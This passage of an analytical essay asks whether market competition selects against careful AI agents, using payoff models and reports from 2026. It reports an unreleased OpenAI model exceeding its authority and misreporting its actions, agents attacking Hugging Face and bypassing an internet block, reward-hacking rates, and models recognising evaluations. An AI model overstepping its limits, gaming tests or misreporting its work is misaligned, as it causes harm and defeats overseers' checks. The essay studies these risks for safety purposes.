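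An extra option can't hurt an agent if nobody else knows about it, but it can if others respond to it. In Schelling's example, a house buyer gets a better price by making himself unable to pay more. Or suppose that being willing to cheat earns an agent 2 per contract on average, but clients who know about it spend 3 on checking its work and pay it 3 less. The agent then earns 1 less per contract than a rival that can't cheat.

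### Who selects, and what they can see

In the evolutionary tournaments, a program copied strategies according to their scores. With commercial agents, people do most of the selecting. Developers decide which behaviour to reward in training and which models to release, and customers decide which ones to buy. They can only act on what they observe, so they may reward harmful behaviour by mistake. Hendrycks gives the example of a dog in Paris that got a steak in 1908 for saving a child from the Seine. It then pushed other children in and got steaks for rescuing them, until people found out.

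Suppose two agents each get 100 tasks. In ten of them, an agent meets an obstacle it can pass only by getting permission or exceeding its authority. One agent stops to ask, and gets permission in time on half of those tasks. The other goes ahead without asking. One overstep in ten does damage equal to the value of 50 tasks.

| | Stops and asks | Carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 95 | 100 |
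| Times it exceeds its authority | 0 | 10 |
| Average damage, in tasks | 0 | 50 |
| Net value, in tasks | 95 | 50 |

The careful agent is worth nearly twice as much. But a customer who tries the other agent on 20 tasks has an 82% chance of seeing no damage, and will probably conclude only that it gets more done. Selection by such customers would favour the worse agent. A developer that runs thousands of tests, or a buyer that hears about other customers' accidents, is more likely to choose well.

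### The model that OpenAI held back

One developer has selected against overreach. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

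Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the shelved model had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Customers would notice this improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. In the example above, someone who counts only finished tasks can't tell an agent that stopped to ask from one that gave up.

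So OpenAI rejected a more persistent agent because it was less restrained, the opposite of what we would expect from the second and third premises. It's hard to say how often developers would do this. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny, since its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and another agent had got around a block on internet access eight days before the announcement. A company without recent incidents might have released the model.

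Holding the model back also didn't keep OpenAI out of the market for long. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI said Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.2's predecessor, GPT-6.1. The report compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be more honest than the shelved model, but OpenAI evidently didn't insist on improvement in every respect.

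### When a careful score isn't careful behaviour

Developers rely on tests to decide which models are careful enough, but different tests can give conflicting results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

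These results are compatible, since a model can stay within the limits of one task and exceed those of another, but they make it hard to say which model is more careful overall. In a passage added six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

If a developer rejects every model that oversteps during testing, careful models will pass, but so will reckless ones that behave well whenever they suspect a test. Repeated selection would then produce models that are good at spotting tests as well as models that are careful. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. This makes GPT-6.2's good scores weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though it doesn't mean the model was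 hiding anything.

Public testing at least gives buyers more to go on. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, publishes a tracker whose measures include reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives these rates:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
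|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. That would be surprising if competition had been removing restraint quickly, since both companies are among the strongest competitors. But leading companies can also afford more safety work, and there were only 25 scenarios. Cheating on a scoring system is also only one kind of overreach, so Grok's high rate isn't evidence that it takes more physical risks in a game, for instance.

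### Reliability as a reason to choose a partner

Hendrycks supports the third premise with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, which made them more capable but harder to understand. He concludes that the desire for performance has outweighed the economic incentives for safety.

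This is better evidence about transparency than about caution, because a system that nobody fully understands can still ask before deleting a file. Buyers also never had the option of a program as transparent as Deep Blue that could do a language model's work. We can't infer from their choices how much performance they would give up for a more careful agent.

Potential partners have a reason to give up some gain to deal with a more careful agent, at least when a less careful one might harm them. Biologists and economists call it partner choice when agents decide whom to deal with. A victim of defection can leave and find someone else instead of retaliating like a tit-for-tat player, and others can refuse to deal with the defector in the first place.

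Suppose agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs for repeated games, where an agent earns 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. A reliable agent keeps its partner and earns 3 every round. A defector loses its partner after each round and approaches a new one. With probability r, the new partner knows the defector's record and refuses to play, so the defector earns nothing that round and averages 5(1 − r) overall. The value of being reliable is the difference, V = 3 − 5(1 − r) = 5r − 2.

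| Chance that a new partner knows the record | Defector's average | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | −2 |
| 20% | 4 | −1 |
| 40% | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | +2 |

Reliability is worthwhile once more than 40% of potential partners know who defected. Those partners can each be weak, because they can refuse to deal with a defector without having the power to punish it. This makes partner choice useful for small customers who could never threaten a large company's agent.

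Partner choice stops working if an agent can change its name, which resets r to zero. In the Vending-Bench Arena, agents appeared under pseudonyms, so r reset to zero between games. Partner choice also fails if the defector doesn't need partners. If an agent that everybody refuses can still earn 3 a round alone, defecting is at least as good as cooperating at every value of r.

That second failure is close to Hendrycks's main worry. He argues that an AI would have reason to cooperate with people only while they have something to offer it. Once AIs are far more capable than us, they may cooperate with each other and treat us roughly as we treat ravens. This is a serious objection to relying on partner choice forever, but it is weaker while people decide which agents run and can replace the ones they distrust.

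A more immediate problem is that people choose agents that are reliable towards them, but such agents aren't necessarily careful with everybody. A company may want an agent that never lies to its managers but misleads its customers. Members of a cartel also value a partner that keeps its word.

#### How people treat AI partners

Some recent experiments are relevant to whether people would reward a reliable AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI or with another person. Some could talk to the AI before every round, some only before the first round of each match, and some not at all. People who could talk to the AI cooperated with it at least as much as people did with a human partner, even if they talked only once per match. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

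People also used different strategies with human and AI partners. With a human partner, 40% played tit-for-tat and 15% cooperated unconditionally. With an AI under the same rules for talking, nobody's play matched tit-for-tat and 40% cooperated unconditionally. They may have decided they didn't need to police a partner that rarely defects. Such trust would help a reliable agent in a market, but also one that built up a good record to exploit later.

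*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studied groups of three people and a computer-controlled player who could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. The researchers described the fourth player as either a human or an AI, and set it to always contribute, match the others or contribute nothing. The group's behaviour, not the fourth player's label, predicted how much people cooperated.

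Equal treatment of humans and AIs helps a careful agent, because people won't penalize it for being an AI. However, people in this experiment saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell which player was failing to contribute. In a market where people see only the total, a free-riding agent would keep its partners.

Neither experiment let anyone choose a partner. Researchers could test the effect of partner choice directly by showing people several agents with accurate records of how often each had kept its promises, making the less reliable agents slightly better at the task, and letting people pick one before each round. The performance gap at which people switch to a less reliable agent would measure how much disadvantage partner choice can offset. Repeating the test with AI agents choosing the partners would show whether they value reliability as much as people do.

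### Liability, rules and contracts

Where partners can't protect themselves, or an agent harms outsiders, the law can make carelessness expensive by making whoever is responsible pay for the harm. This liability deters carelessness only if the expected payment is larger than the gain. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1,000, the fine is $5,000, and the authorities catch one violation in ten. The expected fine is $500, so an agent that only compares fines with profits will break the rule. To deter it, the fine would have to be above $10,000, or the chance of getting caught above 20%.

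Liability also fails when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $2 million uses an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, and a safe agent costs $10,000 a year more. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so the safe agent is well worth the money. But the company can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $2,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge far more for the dangerous agent. The insurer would need a good estimate of the risk, though, which is hard to get for rare accidents by new agents.

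If a rule binds every competitor, such as a requirement that agents ask before they move a customer's money, no company loses business to the others by following it. But the rule has to be enforced on nearly every agent. If one agent in ten escapes the rule and as a result leaves 5% more copies per generation than agents that follow it, the agents that escape become the majority after 46 generations.

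An enforceable contract can change two agents' incentives even without a general rule. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5. If each agent hands over a deposit of more than 2, which it forfeits by defecting, then defecting against a cooperator earns less than 3, and cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does. But this requires someone who can verify a breach. An arbiter can check the price of a drink but will find it much harder to prove that an agent did a job badly on purpose. Contracts also don't protect outsiders, which is why courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing deals.

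Hendrycks himself doesn't think selfish agents are inevitable. He expects every safeguard to have gaps and recommends combining several. If three checks each miss 20% of dangerous agents, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% get past all three. But the checks could all miss the same agents, for example those that recognise when they are being tested, and then 20% might still get through.

### Does ruthless play in a game mean anything?

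Much of the evidence about ruthless agents comes from games, and people disagree about how much it matters. On one view, we can't infer anything from it about how agents behave elsewhere. A poker player who bluffs isn't a liar, because everyone has agreed to play a game that includes bluffing. Likewise, a model that refused to mislead anyone in *Diplomacy* would just be playing badly. When a model is also told to do whatever it takes to win, its ruthlessness may be a sign that it follows instructions well.

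On the opposing view, this is true of poker but not of every simulation. A simulated business isn't obviously a game of deception, and its suppliers and customers haven't agreed to be deceived. Many people would refuse to cheat a pretend customer even if they knew they were being scored only on earnings. On this view, a model should need explicit permission to cheat, and "do whatever it takes" isn't clear enough.

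The more practical objection is that an agent may not be able to tell a game from real life. Developers build simulations to look realistic, and real work often reaches an agent as the same kind of text. An agent that recognises 99% of real tasks will still treat 100 out of every 10,000 as games.

Suppose playing ruthlessly gains 1 if the situation is a game and does damage of 1,000 if it's real. As in the pedestrian example, which used the same numbers, an agent should play ruthlessly only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it's in a game. Clear permission to deceive could make it that sure, which is why permission matters so much to both sides of this dispute.

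The attack on Hugging Face is the best example of conduct in a test that reached the real world. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to solve a hacking challenge before deployment, and they attacked a real company. The models may have mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise, or they may have known it was real and attacked it anyway because that helped with the assignment. Clearer labels on tests might prevent a repeat if the models were confused. Otherwise labels won't help, and developers need to train agents to stay within their limits or keep the limits physically secure. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI physically restricted its models after a further incident by cutting off their internet access before it resumed training.

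So conduct in games is relevant, but some of it much more than the rest. Breaking an alliance in a game about alliances is weak evidence of anything, but breaking the limits that the organisers set on the game is much stronger evidence, because an agent at work has similar limits. To distinguish the two kinds of conduct, a researcher could run the same simulated business under three conditions, telling the model that deception is allowed, that it isn't, or nothing about deception. A model that deceives only when it has permission is probably just playing the game.

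### Caution that varies with the stakes

The argument that competition weeds out careful agents is most convincing for agents that are careful all the time. An agent that asks about everything is slow, and customers will drop it. One response is to train agents to match their caution to how much can go wrong.

Suppose that asking for permission always causes a loss of 1 unit, through delay and annoyance. In 99% of decisions, asking has no benefit. In the other 1%, acting without asking causes an average loss of 300 units.

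| Policy | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|
| Always asks | 1.00 |
| Never asks | 3.00 |
| Asks only when the stakes are high | 0.01 |
| The same, but misses 10% of high-stakes cases and has 5% false alarms | 0.36 |
| The same, but misses 50% of high-stakes cases and has 5% false alarms | 1.55 |

An agent that judges the stakes well avoids nearly all of the loss, so competition does little to weed it out. With 5% false alarms, it needs to recognise only 69% of the high-stakes cases to do better than an agent that always asks.

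It is uncertain whether current models can adjust their caution to the situation. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when repeated games became short, and the Minecraft team was somewhat careful with items that were hard to replace. But most of the models in the shared-fund game contributed about the same amount whether a catastrophe was unlikely or nearly certain.

OpenAI's models give some reason to think that restraint needn't make an agent less useful. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, overreach in OpenAI's test fell from 48% to zero, while the score on a computer-use test rose from 65.7% to 72.6% and the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. OpenAI advertises the drop in overreach as a reason to delegate more work to the model, so it seems to believe that customers will pay for restraint. But GPT-6.1 then became both more persistent and less restrained, which suggests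 that training can easily make an agent bolder everywhere, not just where boldness is harmless.

All of these OpenAI results compare one model with another. A researcher could test whether a single model adjusts its caution to the stakes by giving it the same job on a practice database and a live one, and counting how often it asks before deleting anything. But high-stakes systems also tend to have more people watching them, so an agent that is careful only when watched could appear to respond to the stakes. The experiment would therefore need to vary the monitoring separately, with some live databases that nobody appears to be watching.
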